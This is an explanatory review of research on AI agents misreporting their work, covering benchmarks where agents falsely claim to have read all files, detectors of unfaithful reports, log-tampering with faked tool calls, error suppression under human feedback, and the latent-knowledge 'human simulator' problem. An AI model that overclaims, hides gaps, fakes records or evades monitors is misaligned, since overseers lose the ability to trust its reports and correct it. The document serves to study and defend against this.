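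### How often ordinary reports contain a false or unsupported claim

Admitted mistakes cannot show how common unfaithful claims are, so the researchers also drew a random sample of sessions and took one report from each. They checked 435 reports against the preceding conversation and tool records and found unfaithful claims in 162 of them (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

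The researchers then built FaithDetector to automate the check. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the taxonomy guides what it looks for. FaithDetector receives a report and the record up to that point, picks out the claims that can be checked, and judges each one faithful or unfaithful, giving its evidence and reasons. It does not see whether the user later complained. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

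They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. *Precision* is the share of the claims a method flags as unfaithful that are in fact unfaithful, and *recall* is the share of unfaithful claims it flags. The F1 score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For unfaithful claims, FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93%, a recall of 86.98% and an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%. The average of the two F1 scores, called macro-F1, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple request.

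The published rates imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of these and raised about 42 false alarms. Simply asking a strong model to look for problems missed about 195, or two in five. The counts also imply that around 70% of the unfaithful claims were in the 57 reports that contained at least three of them, so an overseer who finds one unfaithful claim in a report has good reason to check the rest.

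The mismatches FaithDetector catches can be small. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. The simple request turned up no clear problem in that part of the report.

### A controlled test of one kind of claim

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, to test whether an agent had opened all the files it was asked to review. This is a narrower focus than a sample of real reports, which mixes many tasks and kinds of claim. The benchmark's five tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next block of work. Each task involves between 100 and 519 files, all of which fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested.

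Smyth and colleagues tested 12 models, with 20 runs on each task. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers did not pressure the agents to lie, and asked them in the prompts to report how they had scoped the review.

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these, they falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 213 they did not disclose the unread files. Together, these misleading runs made up 80.4% of incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

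The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 100 runs, the lowest rate of any model, but in another 54 it did not mention the gap. An auditor who looked only for false statements would have ranked it the most honest of the twelve. Some misleading reports contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not read 85 of them. Other agents showed that disclosure was easy. Claude Opus 5 stated in one run that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and described the unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

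Agents that left gaps in their review missed more of the planted defects. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many of these runs were on the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. Honest reporting therefore did not go with better work, but an admitted gap shows the user where to look next.

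Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest. Using subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but raised the share of these that misled the user from 80.7% to 93.8%. Overall, delegation reduced the share of all runs that misled the user from 46% to about 31%. But an overseer who knows that a delegated review was incomplete should trust its summary even less than that of an incomplete review done without subagents.

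### Why the two headline rates differ

OverclaimBench measures one kind of misreporting on tasks built to provoke it, so the figures of 55% and 37% are not competing estimates of how often agents misreport. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files with defects spread across them partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. They warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general.

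The 37% includes any report with a false or unsupported claim about the work, even if the only error is one wrong count, so a long report is more likely to be included than a short one. A report that only leaves something out may not be included, whereas OverclaimBench counts undisclosed gaps as misleading. The developers received the reports while working on their own public projects and had agreed to log their sessions, so the sample may not represent companies' private work.

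Excluding omissions lowers the OverclaimBench figure to 35.9% of runs, close to the other study's 37.24%. The closeness is a coincidence, because OverclaimBench measures a single kind of claim on five hard tasks, while the other study covers every kind of claim on whatever work people were doing. OverclaimBench is the better starting point for deciding how far to trust a report of a long file review, and the other study's sampled reports are the better guide for everyday coding.

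### Evidence from other tasks and from users

*AgentSWE* uses a stricter standard, counting only reports that the record contradicts. It compared coding agents' final reports with the agents' actions, the programs they delivered and the feedback they had received. These records contradicted claims of completion in six of 42 reports on building a new agent and three of 19 on improving an existing one. All nine reports, about one in seven, asserted success, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. The samples are small.

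The programs the coding agents produced had the same problem. The benchmark also included tasks that involved adding features to existing agents, and in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something, the modified agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored state contradicted. One was supposed to produce five categories of documentation but left four of them empty on every test case and declared the job complete. So a user who has a coding agent work on another agent may get unreliable reports from both.

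Users outside the laboratory also complain of this problem. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. They found 6,623 instances and sorted them into 23 categories. "Execution misrepresentation", in which an agent gives a false account of its actions, made up 10.3% of instances. One user, for example, found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. The broader group containing this category, which also includes false statements about the agent's tools, surroundings and sources, made up 17.3%.

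These are shares of complaints, not of all the work agents do. Users can complain only about false reports they notice, so convincing ones will be missing. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate the categories, and the failures the users considered most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. This is a good reason to check reports routinely, because overseers who wait until something looks wrong will tend to miss the most serious failures.

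Developers have begun to measure the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the 2026 system cards for its Claude 5 models (the documents a developer publishes about a model's testing). OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. These are companies' audits of their own products, but they show that both developers treat false completion as a separate fault from failing to finish the task.

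OpenAI has also tried to correct this fault through training. It attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the three GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The training may still have helped, since the rate might have been higher without it. The training also used impossible tasks, whereas the OverclaimBench tasks were merely long, and an agent could learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early.

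### Choices that a report leaves out

Claim-by-claim checking starts from what the agent wrote, so it can miss a decision the agent never mentioned. Suppose an agent drops people with missing data from a data set and then correctly reports the average for the rest. The record of the work supports the number, but the user doesn't know that it covers only people with complete data. To find the omission, an auditor has to start from the record and ask what the user would have wanted to know.

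In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 cases. In the first, they deleted several requirements from a task description, and the monitor, the model doing the checking, had to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covered. In the second, they changed a program in five ways that broke documented behaviour but left all existing tests passing. In the third, they cut off real conversations from SWE-chat before the user objected to a decision, and the monitor had to identify that decision and point to the evidence for it.

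Eight models acting as monitors read the raw conversations in the third set and cited at least one correct piece of evidence in only 34% to 55% of cases. For three of the models, the average success rate fell from 67% on the shortest third of the conversations to 42% on the longest third, and overseers most need help with long jobs. The scores may somewhat understate the monitors' ability, because each conversation has only one target decision and a monitor gets no credit for finding a different one that also mattered.

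Sun and colleagues got better results by organising the record first. Their software uses fixed rules to group log entries into units, each containing what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied. Each unit links back to the original entries, and a model then reads the organised version. In the third set, this raised the eight models' range to 37–61%. On the longest conversations, it raised the three models' average by about 11 percentage points.

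They also connected the software to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, a test of an online service had passed because the program reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex told the user that the live connection remained unverified only when the review was added. The five cases were taken from known problems, so they show that the method can work, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

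### When the record is incomplete or false

The most basic difficulty with this approach is that the record may not contain the answer. In the study of unfaithful reports, the researchers could not classify 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records did not establish the state of the work. Code, images or details of the running system were sometimes missing. The researchers do not count a claim as unfaithful just because nobody tested it, and they keep unresolved cases separate from false ones. An overseer can do the same, and run another check when the log is not enough to settle a claim.

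Gaps in the record can also make an honest agent look dishonest. If a subagent reads 50 files and the log covers only the main agent, "we read all the files" will look like an overclaim. The tools in OverclaimBench stored subagents' activity in different ways, so Smyth and colleagues had to combine those records with the main agent's before measuring coverage.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* proposes that agents make the auditor's work easier by putting the evidence in the report. A claim of success would name the version it applies to, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. The agent that promised that a plugin would start normally could have written that the plugin had started in isolation in 19 milliseconds, with a stand-in for the real program, and that startup in the real program was still unchecked. The researchers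 have not tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

A record is also independent evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An auditor who compared the agents' reports with these transcripts could have found a perfect match. The log has to come from software that the agent cannot write to, because otherwise the auditor is comparing two accounts from the same source.

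### Opening a file is not understanding it

Even a complete and genuine log can show only that text reached the model. OverclaimBench counts a file as touched once the model has seen one distinctive line from it, and in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the model saw less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and OverclaimBench does not count this as an overclaim. The benchmark's rates therefore probably understate how often agents exaggerate what they have read.

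Agents rarely reported a defect unless they had received every line that revealed it, and they sometimes missed it even then. They reported 83.2% of defects when all of those lines had reached them, compared with 1.8% when any were missing.

To examine the proofs more closely, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty file and asked it to approve the contents. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, then approved the proof. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it from memory instead of checking the file. They add that an agent might also notice a defect and lose track of it before writing the report.

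A log cannot show whether an agent read a file carefully. Planting defects in the file can test this, because an agent that read it properly should find them, but only someone who already knows what a careful check should find can set up the test. In ordinary work, the record can show that "I read every file" is false, but reviewers can rarely use it to confirm "I checked every file carefully".

Test results have a similar limit. In *AgentSWE*, eleven attempts to build an agent ended development with scores of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples the builder could see. They averaged 9.9 on new cases covering the rest of the requirements. If a builder had reported its high score, the record would have confirmed the report, but the user would still have received an agent that barely worked.

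### When the checker is also a model

Few people have time to compare every claim with a long log, so the checker is usually a language model, which has faults like those of the agent it checks. OverclaimBench used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify each incomplete review as an admission, an omission or an overclaim, and three of the models it tested also came from Anthropic.

Smyth and colleagues reply that ordinary code determines which files the agent touched, and the judge model only classifies how the report describes them. They had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were between omission and overclaim, which don't affect the 80.4% figure. But this shows only that the judge is consistent, since it could misread a certain kind of sentence the same way all eight times.

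FaithDetector has more freedom, since it determines both what counts as a claim and whether the record supports it. The researchers compared its results with labels that one person had made and another had verified, but they warn that the labels may share errors with the detector. FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation had succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector rejected it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

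The researchers therefore present the detector as an aid that points reviewers to evidence and leaves them to make decisions about deployment and security. They suggest focusing on the claims that determine what to merge, release or build on. This approach assumes that reviewers draw the right conclusion from the evidence.

They are more cautious about using a detector to train agents. An agent rewarded for not triggering the detector might learn to write false claims that the detector misses, or to claim almost nothing. To discourage vagueness, they propose testing a scoring system on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate, and one so hedged that it conceals real progress. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one should score well as a report.

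## The case that outside checks cannot reach what the system knows

An auditor can check a report only against evidence outside the system. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, expect this to become a serious limit as systems grow more capable. A system could represent facts about its work that no log, test or inspector would reveal, and people could then learn those facts only by extracting them from the system.

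Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the problem its best-known form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center. By latent knowledge they mean information that a model uses but does not state. They argue that the obvious way to train a model to report what it knows might produce one that reports what people would believe anyway, and that people could not tell the difference by checking its answers. They do not claim that the problem is insoluble.

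### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and many devices that can work together in complicated ways. The owner can watch the camera feed but can't operate the devices well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI operates them.

The AI contains a *predictor*, a model that takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos and judge how good the results look. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos this model would score highly. People only have to recognise a good result, so they don't have to understand the actions.

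However, they can only recognise a good video. A plan that removes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. The owner could install more cameras, which Christiano and colleagues consider sensible but not enough. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

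They propose questioning the predictor instead. Suppose a robber will put a screen in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond. Unless it got the video right by luck, something in its computation must reflect the screen. In this sense, the predictor "knows" that the camera is showing something false. If the owner could ask whether the diamond was really there, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even without an explanation of how the theft worked.

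The predictor produces only videos, so it needs a *reporter*, an extra part that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People can't supply the right answers for the hardest cases, because those cases fool them. Developers therefore train the reporter on cases where people are confident about what happened, such as when a weak AI is running the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope the reporter will keep giving true answers in harder cases.

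### Two reporters with the same score

At least two kinds of reporter would get every training question right. A *direct translator* answers from what the predictor represents as true. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and answers with that.

Christiano and colleagues describe both in terms of Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "abroad". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and converts its coordinates into "in the robber's bag". The human simulator ignores them and applies the person's reasoning to the video and the actions.

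The table gives each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" A fooled camera shows a recording of the diamond on its pedestal.

| Diamond | Camera | Video | Can people tell what happened? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | Honest | Diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Stolen | Honest | Empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| Stolen | Clumsily fooled | Diamond, with the edge of a screen | Yes | "No" | "No" |
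| In the vault | Perfectly fooled | Diamond | No | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Stolen | Perfectly fooled | Diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can use only the first three rows, and both reporters answer those correctly. They therefore get the same score however many such cases the developers collect, including cases of tampering that people can spot. When the camera is perfectly fooled but the diamond is still there, the simulator is right by luck. The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, which is the case the owner built the reporter for.

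Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical model that calculates what its questioner is likely to believe. When asked whether it is honest, this model says yes, as an honest one would.

The same ambiguity could arise in a code review. "No security hole remains" might mean that the model does not represent any hole in the program, or that a competent reviewer would not find one. The two readings give the same answer for every program whose holes the reviewers already know about.

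### Why training may favour the simulator

Training could produce either reporter, since both score equally. It might produce the translator, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But several things could favour the simulator.

One is human error. Suppose ten of 1,000 training questions involve perfect thefts, and the people who label them answer "yes, the diamond is there". The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training rewards the simulator for copying the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to limit the damage, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. They set the issue aside because the two reporters would score equally well even with perfect labels.

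Developers could try to select the translator over the simulator by penalising complicated reporters. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. The translator may well be simpler when the predictor is small. But a larger predictor may describe the world in finer or stranger terms, which makes the dictionary longer. If it describes a room as atoms, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. The simulator doesn't grow with the predictor, because its size depends on the human model. So a preference for simple reporters could start to favour the simulator just as the predictor became more capable than the people checking it.

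Penalising slow reporters is more promising. A translator may have to read many variables, but it can reuse results the predictor has already computed, and this advantage may grow as the predictor does. The simulator has to carry out the human reasoning itself. The penalty helps only if that reasoning takes a lot of computation on the training questions, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether developers could design such questions.

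### Three remedies and their counterexamples

They treat the search for a solution as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training would produce a bad reporter. If the builder can't show that the breaker's case is implausible, the proposal fails.

The Alignment Research Center opened the game to the public in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. The prizes went to proposals that overcame the published counterexamples, and the organisation then described new counterexamples that defeated the winning proposals.

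#### Labels from someone who knows more

A trusted person could run the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the correct answers for training. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and that person exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of only numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer, so training will penalise it.

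But the reporter could instead simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would then match the operator's labels but still fail when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the breaker can give another counterexample of the same kind as long as the predictor represents something that even the best-informed person would miss.

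#### A penalty for waiting to see the video

The predictor must compute what happens in the vault before it can compute what the camera shows. A translator can answer once the predictor has computed where the diamond is, whereas a simulator seems to need the finished video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that rely on the later stages of the predictor's computation.

The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond later, if he can tamper with it undetected. Once he has done so, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can say "yes" before a truthful reporter could answer, and the penalty would reward it for doing so.

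#### A reward for sensitive answers

Another proposal is for developers to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, even when the video stays the same. Two worlds can look identical on camera when the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, while the translator gives different answers.

A reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the number a program uses to start a series of random-looking choices. Suppose a person who saw a certain video would be 95% sure that the diamond was safe. The reporter scrambles the predictor's state into a number from 1 to 100, then answers "no" for 1 to 5 and "yes" for anything higher. Its answers now vary between worlds that look the same, but for reasons unrelated to the diamond. It would miss about 950 of 1,000 thefts that produced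 this video, and raise about 50 false alarms in 1,000 cases where the diamond was safe. Its training score wouldn't fall, because it gives the human answer whenever people are certain.

Some entrants tried to repair the proposal by requiring the answers to be useful to a second AI, for example in working out the predictor's state, since scrambled answers are hard to use. But a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that such a code is harder to construct once developers remove the obvious hiding places, and that its counterexample then needs a further pessimistic assumption.

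Each of these counterexamples describes a predictor that could exist and a reporter that training could produce, but none proves that a solution is impossible. When the original report appeared, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### What feedback rewards when people see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally proves that a related problem can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback when the people giving the feedback see only part of what the agent did. The argument doesn't depend on what the agent represents internally.

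Let *G* be the true value of a run, and *G*<sub>obs</sub> the value that a person would expect it to have, given what they saw. The person may overestimate or underestimate the run:

*E*<sup>+</sup> = max(0, *G*<sub>obs</sub> − *G*) and *E*<sup>−</sup> = max(0, *G* − *G*<sub>obs</sub>).

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *J*(π) is the average of *G* under that policy, and *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π) is the average of *G*<sub>obs</sub>. Training should find the policy with the highest *J*, but feedback comes from people who see only the observations, so training finds the one with the highest *J*<sub>obs</sub>.

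Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with a policy π* that is truly the best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the average overestimate is higher than under π*, and so is *J*<sub>obs</sub>. The agent looks better partly because people have become more wrong about it.
- *Overjustification*: the average underestimate is lower than under π*, but so is *J*. The agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

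Assuming that the same events always produce the same observations, they prove that if training picks a policy that looks better than π* but is worse, that policy must show at least one of these failures. For any policy, *J*<sub>obs</sub> − *J* equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for a policy that looks better than π* but is worse, so its average overestimate must be higher than that of π* or its average underestimate must be lower.

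In their example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. In one version, installing the driver earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent suppressed the error message. The CUDA installation works half the time. The person sees only the log of each command's output. If the log mentions only the driver, they think it equally likely that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure.

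| Policy | True value if CUDA fails | Apparent value if CUDA fails | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and log any error | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and suppress any error | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | Not tried | Not tried | 1.0 | −2.0 |

A successful run is worth 11 under either of the first two policies. The person values a hidden failure at −2 because they average the two explanations for the silence, worth 1 and −5. Training therefore picks the policy that suppresses errors, which the person overestimates by 1.5 points on average. They would rate honest logging higher only if they were more than five-sixths sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

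But a suspicious person can cause the other failure. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the person is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the person values it at −4.4 because they suspect the silence hides a failure. Trying with full logging is worth −2.5, and the person values it correctly, while suppressing errors looks to them like −2.86. So training selects the attempt with full logging, even though it will probably fail.

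In simulations of this example and a similar one, Lang and colleagues gave the training method an exact account of what the person saw and believed. This led to the best policy in three of four cases. The exception was the first CUDA case above, where the installation works half the time. The agent still learned to suppress errors there, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to hide a failure, so the method couldn't learn from the feedback how the person valued each of the two kinds of success.

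The theorem describes ideal training with unlimited feedback, so it doesn't show how often real agents mislead people. The CUDA example is also easy to fix, because logging the commands as well as their output would reveal the instruction to suppress errors. Better records reduce the problem, but the theorem still applies to whatever they leave out.

### An honest translator with the wrong dictionary

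Even if training always produced a translator, a further difficulty from logic would remain. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. The reporter's dictionary is an interpretation, because it links words such as "diamond" to parts of the predictor. A reporter with the wrong dictionary could still be honest in the sense that it never misstates what it finds through that dictionary.

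Training tests a dictionary only by whether it makes people's answers true, which is a weak test. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not", is true under some interpretation. Usually many interpretations work, and a large predictor contains plenty of material for building one.

For instance, the predictor might have one variable, *d*, that is 1 when the diamond is in the vault, and another, *c*, that is 1 when the video shows a diamond and no sign of tampering. The two agree in every training case. A reporter whose dictionary links "the diamond is in the vault" to *c* will translate *c* honestly every time, but will still answer "yes" after a perfect theft, as a human simulator would.

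More training data would eliminate dictionaries that fit by accident. If a predictor had a billion yes/no features that behaved like independent coin tosses, about 950 of them would match any given set of 20 training answers, and almost certainly none would match 100. But *c* would still match, because it reflects the same evidence that people use and so will agree with them on every case they can check.

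The objection is right that more than one translation between an AI's model of the world and a human's could give true answers on the checked cases. This doesn't refute the original argument, because the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* already identifies learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty. But the objection does show that "train the reporter to be honest" doesn't adequately describe the goal. The translation also has to reflect how the predictor's parts affect one another, and perhaps how they developed during training.

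One contest entry proposed that developers change the predictor's state until the reporter changed one answer, rerun the later computation, and check that the other answers changed sensibly. If the reporter now says the diamond has left the vault, for example, it should also say the diamond is somewhere else. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter might detect the artificial change and simulate what a person would say about the altered situation. Such a reporter is possible, but it would be much more complex than one that simply reads *c*. Other researchers hope to find the right dictionary by studying the inside of the network.

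Even a correct translation of the system's internal state would show people only what the system represents. An agent whose file list left out three hidden files could translate its state perfectly and still report that it had read every file. Armstrong's exam has the same limit, and it also requires a solution to the translation problem.

### How far the argument reaches

Overseers can check many status reports without knowing what the model represents. If an agent claims to have read 40 files and a genuine log shows 31, the claim is false whatever the model represented. A human simulator is also harmless when the human it simulates has good evidence, because a well-informed auditor's conclusions are usually true. Each improvement in the record therefore leaves fewer cases where the two reporters disagree.

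Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a version of this reply, in which an AI helps people design further sensors or experiments to expose tampering, and argues that this could fail too. The Hugging Face transcripts partly support the concern, since the faked tool calls in them were similar to a fooled camera, though they were clumsy and left clear evidence. But the possibility that a future system could fool every check is a poor reason to doubt a log that today's agent cannot alter.

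A second reply is that the argument concerns the worst case. Christiano and colleagues accept this and find it plausible that simple training would produce an honest reporter. They aim at the worst case because a method that relies on people detecting when the AI misleads them may fail soon after the AI becomes more capable than they are, perhaps with little warning. So the argument does not establish how likely a particular reporter is to be a human simulator. It does show that, for current and future systems, a perfect score on questions people can check is not evidence of whether the reporter is honest or a human simulator. Developers can learn more from cases where they know something an ordinary reviewer would miss, such as a defect they planted. But a good result there rules out only a reporter that simulates the ordinary reviewer.

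People also face a version of this problem with one another. A manager can't inspect an employee's beliefs, and an employee who says a project is on schedule may believe it or may be guessing what the manager wants to hear. Managers cope by asking follow-up questions, comparing accounts and waiting to see what happens. Nobody demands certainty from colleagues, which is a good reason not to demand it from AI systems. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because colleagues share most of their concepts, and a manager rarely has to wonder whether an employee means something else by "finished". Colleagues also seldom have important information about a project that no other expert could understand or check.

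The argument therefore affects some status reports much more than others. It hardly affects "waiting for input" or "stopped", because the surrounding software determines whether they are true. It doesn't apply to "I opened every file" or "the tests passed on the final version" as long as the record is complete and the agent can't alter it. It also doesn't apply to "the program will start", since the user can check by trying to start it.

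Outside checks can verify only part of what "fairly confident" means in a status report. If people can mark the answers later, they can measure how often answers labelled this way are right, but they can't tell from outside whether the model represents a specific doubt about a particular answer.

The argument is strongest when the overseer has no independent way to check a report. Two examples are "No security hole remains", if the code is too complicated for any reviewer to assess, and "I noticed nothing else you would want to know". The argument does not cover matters of taste or definition, such as whether the code is elegant, because Christiano and colleagues limit it to questions that would have a clear answer for anyone who understood what had happened. Whether the logs are complete is a question with a clear answer. It is also the closest equivalent in ordinary software work to the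 question about the diamond, because an overseer would normally check it by looking at the logs.

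## How far a system's internal state can be read today

If people could reliably read a model's internal state, they could compare a status report with what the system represents instead of relying only on cameras and logs. Researchers have tried asking the model about itself, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and decoding its activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Each method has worked in some experiments, but each also produces another report, such as an admission, a page of reasoning or a list of words, which people must interpret and check.

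### Asking a model about a planted thought

A model's description of its own state may sound plausible without reflecting that state. To test this, researchers need to know the state in advance, so they plant one, as Lindsey did in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe one way to construct a representation of a concept for planting. For example, they ask a model to talk about lightning, record its activations just before it answers, and subtract the average activations for 100 other concepts. The difference represents lightning. Researchers can add it to the model's activations while the model processes other text, then ask the model whether it notices anything.

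*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the wording of one such test. The user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model, and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" A second model grades the answer. The first model passes only if it says it noticed a thought about the right word or a closely related one, so a model that always answers just "yes" fails.

Lindsey concluded that current models have at least a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness", but acknowledged that the setting is unlike anything in the models' training or use. Gurnee and colleagues found a stronger sign that such answers depend on the planted state. Their model named the planted concept in 54% of trials. When they disabled the 1% of attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) that best relayed this kind of content,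 the rate fell to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower it.

A negative answer is less informative, because a model can represent something about its own processing and still deny it when asked. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted a concept in a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model while it processed some text, removed the concept, and then asked the model about it. The model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not they had planted anything, but its middle layers contained signs of detection that did not reach the answer.

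These tests show that a self-report can depend on the state it describes. They don't show that a report like "I read every file" depends on it, because nobody has planted the answer and the report covers a long job instead of one concept. Models can also be wrong about their own methods. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it got the result. They compare this with the fictitious explanations people often give of their own behaviour.

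### Confessions

Developers can also train a model to give better accounts of itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task isn't penalized for admitting it.

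OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and reports that the probability of a false negative, where the model broke its instructions and did not confess, averaged 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. If it broke them 20% of the time, it would have failed to confess 22%. An overseer deciding how far to trust a confession that reports no violations needs to know the share of violations the model fails to confess.

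OpenAI also tested whether the model would learn to fool the judge, using a deliberately weak judge for both main answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the weak judge in its main answers, so that judge's scores rose while a stronger judge's scores fell. The confessions became more accurate over the same training, and eventually the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

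That may stop being true when the judge can't check the evidence. The training doesn't need labels showing what the model did, so the reward depends on what the judge finds convincing. A confession that matches the judge's beliefs would score as well as one that matches the model's internal state, which is the problem of the two reporters again. The experiment gives some reason to expect honesty when a stronger judge can see the cheating, but it doesn't cover cheating that no judge could see.

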